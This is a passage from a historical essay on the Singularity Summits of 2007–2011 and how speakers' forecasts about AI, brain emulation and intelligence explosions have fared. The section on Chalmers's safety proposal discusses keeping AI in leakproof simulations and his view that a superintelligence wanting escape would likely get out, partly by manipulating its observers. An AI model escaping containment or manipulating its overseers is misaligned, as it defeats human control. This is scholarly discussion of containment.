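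The blogger thought Kurzweil was picking "low-hanging fruit" and avoiding his smartest critics. That seems fair about the neural code, because Horgan had named a specific piece of missing knowledge rather than merely saying that he couldn't imagine a thinking machine. Kurzweil's list has the same flaw as Norvig's story about Arthur C. Clarke, since Kurzweil picked cases in which the doubters turned out to be wrong. John McCarthy expected quick success when he convened the first AI conference in 1956, and a list of forecasts like his would make the skeptics look good.

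### The rapture for nerds

Wood reports that Horgan also scolded believers at the Summit for "rhetoric that is more appropriate to religion than science." Horgan developed this argument the following May in *Science Cult*, a Newsweek article that called the movement "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science" (Horgan, 2009). He has often repeated the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod's joke that the singularity is "the rapture for nerds."

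This was a reasonably accurate description of the mood. Grossman also thought the Summit felt like a religious movement, and even The Daily Grail's blogger, who was fascinated by the subject, sensed a "rapture-like" effect on some people. Kurzweil was 60 and taking 250 supplements a day in the hope of living long enough to benefit.

None of this can refute a forecast, any more than Hofstadter's remark about Kurzweil's fear of death could, and a little probability theory explains why. The fact that people believe in the singularity should change the odds of its happening as follows:

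new odds = old odds × (chance they would believe it if true ÷ chance they would believe it if false)

If Horgan is right that these people want to live forever and would believe in the singularity whether or not it is coming, then the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1, and the odds don't change. Their enthusiasm is then not evidence for or against the singularity.

In 2010 Horgan complained that The New York Times had treated the singularity as credible because smart, accomplished people believed in it. He knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, he said, and their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. By the same logic, the resemblance to Catholicism doesn't make Kurzweil's forecast any less credible. Horgan also began to wonder whether Kurzweil still believed what he said or was just selling books and health supplements, but Kurzweil's motives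 have no bearing on when machines will match people.

The argument about motives is useful once the scientific argument has succeeded, because it helps explain why intelligent people would believe something false. But Horgan had a motive too. He had published two books about the limits of science and would have looked foolish if scientists had suddenly explained the mind. Unlike most prophets, Kurzweil made a prediction that everyone could check, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

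### AI without the neural code

In *Science Cult*, Horgan wrote that cracking the neural code would allow engineers to transfer the brain's "programming tricks" to computers and make them smarter. He never quite said that AI was impossible without the code, and in 2016 he applied the claim mainly to uploading and to merging brains with machines. But the argument counts against AI only if there is no other good way to get the software it needs. Kurzweil, like Horgan, expected much of that software to come from studying the brain.

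Horgan and Kurzweil were both mostly wrong. To show how far behind machines were, Horgan's 2008 article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had acknowledged that computers couldn't tell cats from dogs unless somebody painstakingly programmed them to. Within a few years neural networks could do it without hand-written rules about ears and whiskers. Programmers trained a network by showing it labeled pictures and adjusting its connections after each mistake.

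Language models learn in a similar way. *Proust among the Machines* (Koch, 2019) describes an early one with more than a billion connections, trained on eight million web pages. The model predicts the next word in a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the connections to make that word slightly more likely next time. After enough repetitions the model can write fluent prose, and nobody needs to know how a brain stores a word to train it.

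The units in these networks usually pass on a single number, roughly like a neuron's firing rate. Horgan had called the rate code crude and inefficient, and compared it to communicating by humming at different pitches, but it was apparently good enough for these networks. Researchers still can't fully explain how a trained network represents information, so engineers built these systems without solving the neural code or its equivalent in the machine.

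Neuroscience did help AI. Artificial neurons began as simplified copies of real ones, and the design of the first successful image networks drew on research on the visual cortex. But these were old, general ideas, and they left nearly all the questions on Horgan's list unanswered.

This also undermines Horgan's claim that faster computers would not bring thinking machines closer. Norvig blamed slow computers for the failure of his student network. Hardware was never enough by itself, but with enough of it, people could train software they had no idea how to write. Kurzweil's argument about the genome looks better than his argument about brain scans, because a fairly short learning program can produce something enormously complicated if it has enough data.

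Horgan had a stronger argument about uploading. Engineers could copy a brain without understanding all its thoughts, but they would have to know which details to copy. If timing or hormones carry some of the brain's information, a map of its connections will leave that information out. Neuroscientists have not settled which details matter, and Scientific American's *Why consciousness is the hardest problem in science* still treats whether brain research will explain consciousness or "hit another wall" as an open question. Kurzweil's forecast of a reverse-engineered brain by 2030 looks very unlikely to come true.

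### Since the debate

Mind Matters reports that Horgan was still a skeptic in 2021, when he endorsed Erik J. Larson's book criticizing the claims made for AI. That was before ChatGPT, so the endorsement is little evidence of how he judges later systems. In his 2025 interview with Hofstadter, he asked whether an intelligence explosion was a serious possibility, but asking the question doesn't show that he had changed his mind.

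In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news story, reported that Kurzweil stands by his old forecast for 2029. He still expects people to merge with AI by 2045 and become up to a million times more intelligent. Two months later, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) included opinions from six people, among them Kurzweil and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

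## David Chalmers, 2009: a philosopher who made the argument precise

In 2008 Horgan argued that faster computers bring nobody closer to building a mind until someone cracks the brain's code. At the next Summit, in New York, David Chalmers argued that engineers might build one without cracking it. Chalmers, a philosopher, directed the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University. He had made his name by arguing that a full account of what the brain does would not explain why we have conscious experience. He still thought the case for a singularity was good and that academics were wrong to neglect it. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) billed him beside Kurzweil.

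Discover describes a funny talk in which Chalmers admitted to being an outsider and played with the believers' assumptions. When he posted a written version online the next spring, he called himself "still an amateur on these topics" in a note that Integral Options (2010) reposted.

### The talk and Kurzweil's answer

Chalmers spoke on October 3, 2009. He analyzed I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and compared four ways to build a machine whose intelligence could keep growing. Wood (2009) reports in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* that Chalmers called direct programming "really hard," machine learning "still hard," and copying a brain "not extendible." He favored simulated evolution. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) explains that researchers would put programs into a simulated world and keep selecting the smartest until some matched human intelligence.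 Those programs would then create smarter ones inside their own world.

Kurzweil closed the day by responding to the other speakers. The New Atlantis reports that he disputed much of what Chalmers had said, mostly about the best route to the singularity, and that he considered some of Chalmers's questions unimportant. He was replying to Chalmers when he said that the purpose of copying a brain is to learn how intelligence works.

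Chalmers had argued only that better copying does not by itself lead beyond human intelligence, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. This is compatible with Kurzweil's answer, and Chalmers later agreed in print that emulated brains could help researchers find a method that does lead further.

### What the Summit prompted

The written version, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010), appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In its first footnote, Chalmers writes that the invitation to the Summit "spurred" him to think further about ideas that had interested him since he was a student, and he thanks several people for comments, including Hofstadter, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, and Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute.

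The Summit prompted the paper, but Chalmers already agreed with the organizers about the central idea. In his 2012 follow-up, *The Singularity: A Reply*, he traced his interest to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory. He felt as though he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself, but he suspected he had absorbed it from others, such as Hans Moravec. In 1996 he argued for it on Australian television in a discussion with Rodney Brooks, and a year later he found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website. Inviting him was still a success for the organizers, and MIRI continues to list him among its notable past speakers.

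Hofstadter had complained in 2006 that competent people would not examine the idea of a singularity. Chalmers's paper drew 26 commentaries in the same journal, from philosophers, AI researchers, a physicist, an economist and others. By his rough count, four were wholeheartedly in favor of the singularity, eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly skeptical and seven rejected it. These figures are not a survey of academic opinion, since Kurzweil and several other Summit speakers were among the contributors. Chalmers was more interested in whether the skeptics had said where his argument failed. He thought only three of the seven had engaged with it in detail.

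### The argument and its escape clause

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, with each step holding only if no "defeater" gets in the way:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
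3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers set out the argument this way to make skeptics say which premise is false, since anyone who accepts all three has to accept the conclusion.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others involve motivation, such as when governments ban the research or the machines themselves decide that they do not want successors. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his argument would then amount only to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something stops it. If a machine tried to design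 a better one and failed because it lacked the ability, that would show that a premise is false rather than count as a defeater.

Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion. But when he discussed a possible ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not impose one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

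### Will there be human-level AI?

Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as the brain does. He measured intelligence purely by behavior, so John Searle's objection that such a system would not really understand anything does not affect the argument. A machine that merely acted superintelligent would change the world just as much.

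This also answers part of Horgan's case. Chalmers pointed out in 2012 that "brute force" emulation could come before any theory of how the mind works. Engineers would still have to know which physical details to copy, but he allowed plenty of time for that. Replying to a critic who thought the brain too complex, he gave researchers a century to simulate cells and their connections, another for whatever else matters inside the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates."

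Chalmers's forecasts were far more cautious than Kurzweil's. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over half. The philosopher Richard Brown, who heard him give the talk again in New York, recalled in a comment under *The Singularity and Simulation* that Chalmers had suggested AI might arrive within 3,000 years. Allowing so much time makes the premise easier to accept, but a reader can accept it without expecting anything dramatic in their own lifetime.

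Chalmers also argued that evolution had produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman of the Institute and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a problem with this argument in their commentary. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked how hard it was would be living on such a planet and would find that evolution had succeeded there. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that the process is easy to repeat.

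Shulman and Bostrom also noted that intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses, and that this evidence is free of the same bias. Chalmers agreed but still conceded that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role. This was a retreat from his Summit talk, where he had said that human intelligence was the proof of concept for his favorite method.

### From human level to beyond

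The case for the second premise depends on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. As Chalmers put it, better sex does not make our babies geniuses. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, because programmers nearly always find ways to improve a program.

The best argument for the first premise is brain emulation, but emulation is not an extendible method, so it cannot support the second premise on its own. To fill this gap, Chalmers suggested that emulated brains, running on fast hardware and in large numbers, would soon discover an extendible method. This seems plausible, but it is an extra assumption.

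An attendee raised a more basic doubt in a post titled *David Chalmers* (2009): "Maybe human-level intelligence is all that's possible." Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop so close to the upper limit. He could not rule that out, but computers are already far better than people at arithmetic and chess, so at least some mental abilities can exceed the human level.

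### The proportionality assumption

The argument depends most on its third premise. Good had assumed that a smarter machine would design a still smarter one, and so on. Chalmers saw that this requires a "proportionality thesis," the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 percent smarter than its designer can design a machine about 10 percent smarter than itself.

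He gave an example of how this could fail. A gain of 10 percent might lead to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the original human designers score 100, the two cases are:

proportionate gains: 100 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × ...

halving gains: 100 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ...

| Generation | Proportionate gains | Halving gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
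| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

With proportionate gains, the machines pass a hundred times the human score at generation 49. With halving gains, they never reach 122, even though every machine is smarter than the one that built it. So AI+ and endless self-improvement can occur without an explosion.

If the gains shrink more slowly, starting at 10 percent and then falling to a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, the score has no ceiling. But it takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to grow a hundredfold. A skeptic therefore needs to prove only that returns fall quickly enough, even if intelligence has no limit.

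Chalmers acknowledged that growth in intelligence may be explosive on one scale but not on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restated the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. This version needs an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and something people care about, such as doing science. An explosion in programming skill would matter much less if scientific ability did not rise with it.

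McDermott objected in his commentary that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit, as the halving case does. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in his series must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. This is logically correct, but it does not show that anyone could build such a series. McDermott's objection still applies to the claim that each machine will be able to build the next, and Chalmers agreed that this claim was open to question. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole argument might depend on it.

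A teacher in an audience at Berkeley tested Good's argument with a parody. A superteacher, better than any existing teacher at all teaching, could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching. The result would be a "teaching explosion," which nobody expects. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the brain's capacity would eventually limit them anyway. Machines that design machines may escape the brain's limits, but the parody shows that the form of Good's argument is not enough, and its defenders need evidence about how much each gain in design ability would improve the next machine.

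### Thorstad's critique

Chalmers offered little such evidence. His main example was that a fairly small difference in design ability, like the one between Alan Turing and an average person, can make a large difference to the results. Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. More than a decade later, in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis," published in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that this example shows a large return at one point in history, whereas the argument needs large returns at every step. He also objected that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design things, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design the computer.

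Thorstad then gave reasons to expect returns to fall. Researchers usually find the easy ideas first. By one estimate, keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Better hardware also brings less than proportionate gains in performance. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear improvement.

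This is a strong reply to anyone who treats proportionality as the natural assumption, but a weaker reason to think an explosion unlikely. The chip industry had to hire and train its extra researchers, whereas people can copy a program that does research onto as many computers as they have, so effort could rise along with the difficulty of the work. Thorstad also defined the singularity as a leap that takes years or months at most, while Chalmers's official argument allowed decades for each step.

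Chalmers had made a similar point about effort in his reply to McDermott. Even if machines could not become much cleverer than people, he wrote, a machine might do in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. But much of that time went into building reactors and enriching uranium, which faster thinking would not have cut to a second. Thorstad lists such bottlenecks among his reasons for doubt, and they would slow a speed explosion too.

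Thorstad and Chalmers disagree partly about the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, while Chalmers claimed only that the case was good enough to take seriously. Chalmers said in 2012 that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

### Keeping the machines in a simulation

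Chalmers's proposal for safety followed from his preference for simulated evolution. If intelligent programs live in a simulated world, people can study them before giving them any access to the real one. According to Wood, his rules at the Summit were to build AI only in simulated worlds, allow no way out, put no information in, and go slowly. The reason to keep information out is that a superintelligence that knows about human psychology could work out how to make its observers release it.

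One reader of Wood's post found the idea of caging intelligent beings repugnant and thought they would come to regard people as jailers. Another pointed out that ordinary software can often detect that it is running inside a simulated computer. Chalmers accepts much of this in his paper. He argues that a simulated world from which nothing leaks would be useless because people could not observe it, and he concludes that a superintelligence that wants to escape "almost certainly will." He still thinks the method would gain time with the earlier, weaker systems. He adds that switching those systems off would be a form of genocide if they were conscious, so he suggests slowing the simulation down instead.

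Engineers later did nearly the opposite of what he advised. They trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so these systems start with the information about people that he wanted to withhold.

### Uploading and language models

Chalmers saw only four possibilities for humanity in a world with machines far more intelligent than people: extinction, isolation, inferiority, or joining the machines. He preferred the last, which would probably mean uploading.

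To argue that an upload would be conscious, Chalmers imagined a surgeon replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behavior never changes. If consciousness vanished along the way, it would have to disappear suddenly with the loss of one neuron, or fade while the person went on sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both hard to believe and concluded that consciousness depends on how a system is organized, whatever it is made of. This is consistent with his view that science cannot fully explain consciousness, because he thinks consciousness is equally mysterious in neurons and in silicon.

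Chalmers was less sure that the upload would be the same person. An identical twin with exactly the same organization would still be somebody else, so copying a person's organization is not enough to show that the upload is that person. Hofstadter had accepted in 2007 that a detailed enough copy of a person is that person. Chalmers thought gradual replacement was the safest way to survive. According to Bailey's report in the collection *Singularity Summit 2009*, he also speculated that a superintelligence might rebuild dead people from the records they left.

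The neuron argument applies only to systems organized like a brain, so it does not show whether a language model is conscious. Chalmers took up that question in a November 2022 talk, which he published as "Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?" He put the chance that the models of the time were conscious at under 10 percent, partly because they lacked internal feedback loops and did not act as unified agents. But he thought engineers might well supply what was missing, and he saw at least a 20 percent chance that successors with senses, memory and the ability to act would be conscious within a decade.

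These doubts do not count against his 2010 argument, because in it he measures intelligence by behavior, and the argument would apply equally to machines that feel nothing. The success of language models is more relevant to his forecasts. In 2009 he had favored simulated evolution over machine learning, which went on to produce those models.

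## Brain and mind researchers, 2009–2011: what machines were said to lack

Chalmers treated human intelligence as one level that machines would surpass, and left it to others to explain how the brain reaches that level. Several researchers who study this spoke at the Summits between 2009 and 2011. They disagreed about how much of a living brain an engineer would have to copy, and some of their arguments helped the case of those who believed in the Singularity.

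### A badly built mind

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, talked in 2009 about the defects of people rather than machines. He had recently published *Kluge*, a book named after engineers' slang for a clumsy fix that works, in which he argued that the mind is closer to duct tape than to a supercomputer. According to Wood (2009), in *The human mind as a flawed creation of nature*, the organizers had put the book on the Summit's reading list. An attendee who wrote for Discover thought the book made the talk unnecessary.

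Marcus's main evidence was memory. A brain doesn't store each item in a specific place as a computer does, and people forget where they left their keys. People are also prone to framing effects, giving different answers to the same question when its wording changes. He concluded that human biology is an accident and that there is room for improvement, "if we dare."

The blogger for The New Atlantis found this "short on evidence and long on opinion." Marcus had begun by warning that an apparent bug in the mind may be a useful feature, but hadn't applied that warning to his own examples. The criticism is fair, because a memory that works by association may fail to recall where the keys are but is good at recalling whatever is relevant to the situation.

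The objection does little to weaken the argument for a singularity, though. Chalmers's argument depends on human intelligence being some way below the upper limit. Even if every quirk is a sensible compromise for a brain that runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, a machine in a data center doesn't have to make the same ones. So Marcus gave believers modest support on how intelligent a machine could become but none on when that would happen, and his argument had no bearing on consciousness.

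Marcus's view challenges Kurzweil's hope of finding a few simple principles in the brain and building a machine on them. If evolution patched the mind together, there may be no such principles. Kurzweil spoke on "How to Create a Mind" at the 2012 Summit, and Marcus attacked his theory in The New Yorker that year. In *Gary Marcus on AI*, Danaylov (2012) interviewed Marcus about the article.

### One cell and a million lines of code

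Dennis Bray, a biologist at Cambridge, and Terry Sejnowski, who runs a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute, debated copying brains at the end of the first day in 2010. According to an attendee who wrote about the session for SmartData Collective, Bray spent half an hour on how a single cell works and what nobody yet understood about it. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, and researchers had barely begun to decode the connections between them. Bray asked how anyone could model a machine on something they didn't understand.

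Sejnowski agreed that the complexity was daunting. He showed a simulation of a nerve cell releasing a chemical signal, set to the music from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and said faster computers would let scientists model the rest step by step. He added that incomplete models would still be useful because "they'll show us what's missing."

Bray was much less hostile to AI than the debate suggests. In *Brain vs. Machine*, a short essay for the blog of a book about the singularity, Bray (2011) expected machines to be able to match people at any specified intellectual task, except for awareness, within a decade. That meant about 2021, eight years before Kurzweil's date for a machine passing the Turing test. The forecast was too early, and "any specified task" is a weaker standard than AGI because a different machine could do each task.

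Bray thought science was "still in the dark ages" on the other question, whether anybody could build a working copy of a human brain. His best example was the synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Modelers were representing it with a single line of code, although it contains many hundreds of kinds of protein and grows and shrinks as an animal learns.

Figures from the same Summit show how crude the models were. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported an estimate by IBM's Dharmendra Modha that simulating the brain would take 3.2 petabytes of memory. With 220 trillion synapses in the cortex, that comes to:

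3.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 2.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses ≈ 15 bytes per synapse

Suppose instead that a model tracked 300 proteins at each synapse and used four bytes for each protein. It would need 1,200 bytes per synapse, about 80 times as much. Exponential growth could provide this in six or seven doublings, just as it could accommodate the extra brain chemistry that Steven Rose suspected. But it wouldn't provide the 300 numbers to enter for each of 220 trillion synapses, and Bray's argument is strongest on this point.

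Sejnowski also told Ganapati that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain. Kurzweil derived that number by taking his estimate of 50 million bytes for the compressed genome, assigning half to the brain, and converting that half into lines of code. Bray's half-hour talk on the cell answers this well. A genome works only inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it, and physics folds the proteins without further instructions. A programmer growing a brain from the genome's instructions would also have to write code for the cell.

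Sejnowski was more careful in print. His Scientific American article *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* described a quarrel between Modha and Henry Markram, the head of the Blue Brain project in Switzerland. Modha had announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, which Markram called a "hoax." Modha's simulated neurons were little more than cell bodies that fired simplified pulses, while Markram's had branches, ion channels and realistic synapses. Sejnowski thought that simple models might leave out something essential, and that detailed models required a nearly infinite number of facts, many of them unknown. The activity in both groups' simulations resembled sleep or epilepsy more than the behavior of a cat.

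This is a problem for his claim that incomplete models reveal what is missing. A simulation that seems to be having a seizure is clearly wrong, but any of hundreds of omissions could be the cause.

Modha expected a supercomputer to simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019. Computers exceeded his memory estimate soon afterward, but nobody has produced a working copy of a human brain, so Bray was right about the timing. Sejnowski, who had helped develop neural networks in the 1980s, did better with his other forecast. He wrote that building a brain might not be necessary or desirable, and that engineers would use its principles in devices such as "cognitive" cars, which would reason from experience and probabilities. Bray had dismissed the likeness between artificial neural networks and biology as purely superficial. He was probably right about that too, but the networks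 worked anyway, which is consistent with his own distinction between a machine's abilities and its resemblance to a brain.

### Tooby's idiot savants

John Tooby, an anthropologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a founder of evolutionary psychology, asked in his 2010 talk whether the design principles of natural intelligence could "unleash breakthroughs in AI." MIRI's archive has a recording but no transcript. In his closest published statement, *The Great Pivot*, Tooby (2009) predicted that an all-purpose AI would remain elusive "for the foreseeable future."

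Tooby thought researchers were wrong to look for methods of reasoning that work on any subject. Evolution, he believed, had instead built specialized programs, each of which exploits a fact about one small part of the world. Examples of such facts are that two solid objects can't occupy the same place, that a baby your mother nurses is your sibling, and that parallax, the difference between what your two eyes see, shows how far away something is. A program with such a fact built in can ignore endless possibilities that a general reasoner would have to consider. Tooby therefore wanted engineers to discover these programs, build many more, and connect them into a "mosaic AI."

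Tooby (2015) put the claim more strongly in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, arguing that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. On this view, there could be no master algorithm, and adding more transistors would not be enough to produce intelligence.

A version of this law is a theorem. There are eight possible sequences of three binary digits. After each of the four possible openings, the third digit is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. Every program that sees the first two digits and guesses the third therefore gets exactly four of the eight right, so a program that does better on some sequences must do worse on others.

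But the theorem counts all sequences equally. In the real world, the same regularities recur across many subjects, so one method of learning can do well in most of them. Language models are the best evidence against Tooby. Nobody gave them separate programs for family relations and for physics, yet one model can answer questions about both, as well as translate and write software. Much of this ability came from more computing power, which he said wouldn't happen. Training does create specialized parts inside the network to some extent, as he could have replied, but engineers didn't have to identify those parts first.

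Tooby's argument about intelligence had implications for timing, and it also challenged the idea that intelligence is a single quantity a machine could keep increasing. The organizers put him on a panel about narrow and general intelligence with Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Shane Legg, who was about to start DeepMind with Hassabis. Legg was a suitable opponent because his talk that year was on universal measures of intelligence.

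In the 2015 essay Tooby also argued that AI wasn't dangerous, because it had only trivial motives and could take few actions. He thought it would be "insane" to give machines real desires and the power to act on them. AI companies have since built agents that pursue assigned goals on computers for hours, so at least his point about AI's few actions no longer holds.

### Koch and the mathematics of consciousness

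Christof Koch, then a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, spoke in 2011 on "The neurobiology and mathematics of consciousness." The archive has only a recording of the talk, but the mathematics was almost certainly Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which he and Koch had explained in IEEE Spectrum in 2008.

They started from a digital camera with a million light sensors. If each sensor is either on or off, the camera has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but nobody thinks it is conscious. They thought the reason was that the sensors don't affect one another. In simplified form, the theory measures:

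integrated information = information from the whole system − information from its parts taken separately

For example, suppose each of two switches copies its own previous state. Anyone who sees both switches now can work out both previous states, which is 2 bits of information. Each switch alone gives 1 bit about its own past, so the integrated information is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. Now suppose each switch copies the other's previous state. Together they still give 2 bits about the past, but neither alone gives any information about its own past, so the integrated information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

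Koch and Tononi's evidence came from brain damage. The cerebellum is a powerful computer, but people who injure it stay conscious. It consists of modules that barely interact, so the theory gives it a low score. The cortex and thalamus are densely connected, and people can't lose much of them without losing consciousness. This fits the theory well but doesn't confirm it, because the score can be calculated only for very simple systems, not for a brain.

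The theory has almost no bearing on intelligence. Koch and Tononi argue that a conscious being needs no language, memory, emotion or contact with the world. The theory matters much more for uploading. If the chips in Chalmers's neuron-by-neuron replacement keep the brain's connections, the result could be conscious under the theory. The same does not necessarily hold for a program that simulates those connections on an ordinary computer, because the computer's own circuits are wired quite differently.

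Koch seems to have changed his mind about that case. In 2008 he wrote that computers made from ordinary logic gates would probably be enough to reproduce what brains do, "including consciousness." By 2019, in *Proust among the Machines*, he argued that if the theory is right, experience has to be part of a machine's physical structure, and even a perfect simulation of a brain running on a conventional computer would feel nothing.

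Language models have exposed a conflict in the 2008 article. Koch and Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for the gist, and said that no program came close to passing. AI systems now do this routinely, so either they are conscious, which Koch's later view rules out on ordinary hardware, or the test was a bad one. The second is more likely, because a machine's description of a picture doesn't show how its parts are connected.

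In 1998 Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 he conceded. Researchers still disagree about whether machines can be conscious. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, ties consciousness to life rather than computation. Under Koch's theory, running the right program isn't enough either, but a machine that isn't alive could still be conscious.

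Koch touched on timing in 2011 when he described the wiring diagram of the roundworm that Brooks later cited and pointed out that nobody knew how the animal "thinks." This was consistent with what he had told Horgan in 2008, that he shared a colleague's doubts about an imminent singularity.

### Two professional skeptics

The remark about the worm is known because Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, repeated it in his Scientific American column *In the Year 9595*. Shermer also spoke in 2011, about ten thousand years of political and economic progress, but he disputed the singularity in the column, which appeared the following January. He wrote that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be," and that human-level AI was centuries away.

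Shermer saw nothing special about our time, so he distrusted any prophet who expected the biggest event in history within his own lifetime. If the event were equally likely in every year from 2011 to 9595, the chance of its happening by 2045 would be 34 in 7,584, or less than half a percent. But the years aren't equally likely. After thousands of generations without computers, people had built them within living memory, so 2011 was already an unusual time to forecast AI.

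Shermer's other argument was about feeling. He had asked David Ferrucci, who led the team behind IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, whether the machine knew it had won *Jeopardy!* Ferrucci jokingly said yes, "Because I told it that it won." Shermer was right that Watson felt no triumph, but a machine could match human intelligence without feeling anything.

James Randi, the magician who exposed psychics and faith healers, spoke in 2010 on whether there is such a thing as scientific consensus. The press release *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010) billed him as a "Magician-Skeptic," but nothing in the talk's title or the publicity suggests that he disputed the singularity.

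### Marcus against the language models

Marcus, now an emeritus professor, has become one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. His 2009 talk made no forecast about AI, so his criticism doesn't reverse an earlier position. In 2009 he complained that the brain's memory was unreliable while a computer's was exact, and he now makes similar complaints about AI. Language models are computer programs, but their memory is more like the brain's. Training spreads what they learn over billions of connections, no fact is stored at a single address, and they recall some facts incorrectly.

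In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (November 2026) argued that this unreliability was one reason companies were getting poor returns. He had warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. He expected a price war in which no company kept a lead, because they were all training similar systems on similar data. He accepts that the systems may be improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. He may be right about the investors, but the technology can progress rapidly even while prices fall and profits stay thin.

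He also thinks the technology is dangerous. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed fake pornography, phishing, disinformation and that October's wave of computer break-ins as harms, but noted that the effect on jobs had been milder than some people expected. He told Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, that AI would lead to deaths. After technology executives met President Trump in September, Marcus argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that the industry could not be left to regulate itself.

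A technology can be both unreliable and dangerous. Small error rates compound, as in Norvig's five-digit example, so an AI system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will almost never finish a 500-step business process without a mistake. But if a criminal uses AI for 500 independent attacks, each with a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 percent.

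In December 2026, at a technology conference in Dubai, Marcus called for global regulation modeled on the American Food and Drug Administration and said that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026). That forecast is compatible with Kurzweil's, which is still 2029.

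## Tyler Cowen, 2011: the argument from slow growth

On the second morning of the 2011 Summit, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes a popular economics blog, argued that economic growth in the United States had slowed down. Norvig had told the 2007 audience that growth was not speeding up.

### The low-hanging fruit

Cowen had made his case that January in *The Great Stagnation*, a 15,000-word e-book. Klein (2011), in a review of the same title, thought it well worth its $4. Cowen argued that America had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit," such as cheap land, the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and schooling for bright children who had previously gone without, and that most of it was gone by the 1970s. He thought the internet, though impressive, had done little for growth, jobs or productivity, according to the summary in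 ITIF's *Debate on "The Great Stagnation"* (2011), an event at a Washington think tank.

He gave his main figures at a conference later that year, in a debate that Worth's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Believe Tech Is Central Economic Driving Force* records. Median income had not risen since 1997 and was up only about 25 percent since 1973. Over 38 years that comes to:

1.25^(1/38) ≈ 1.006, or about 0.6 percent a year

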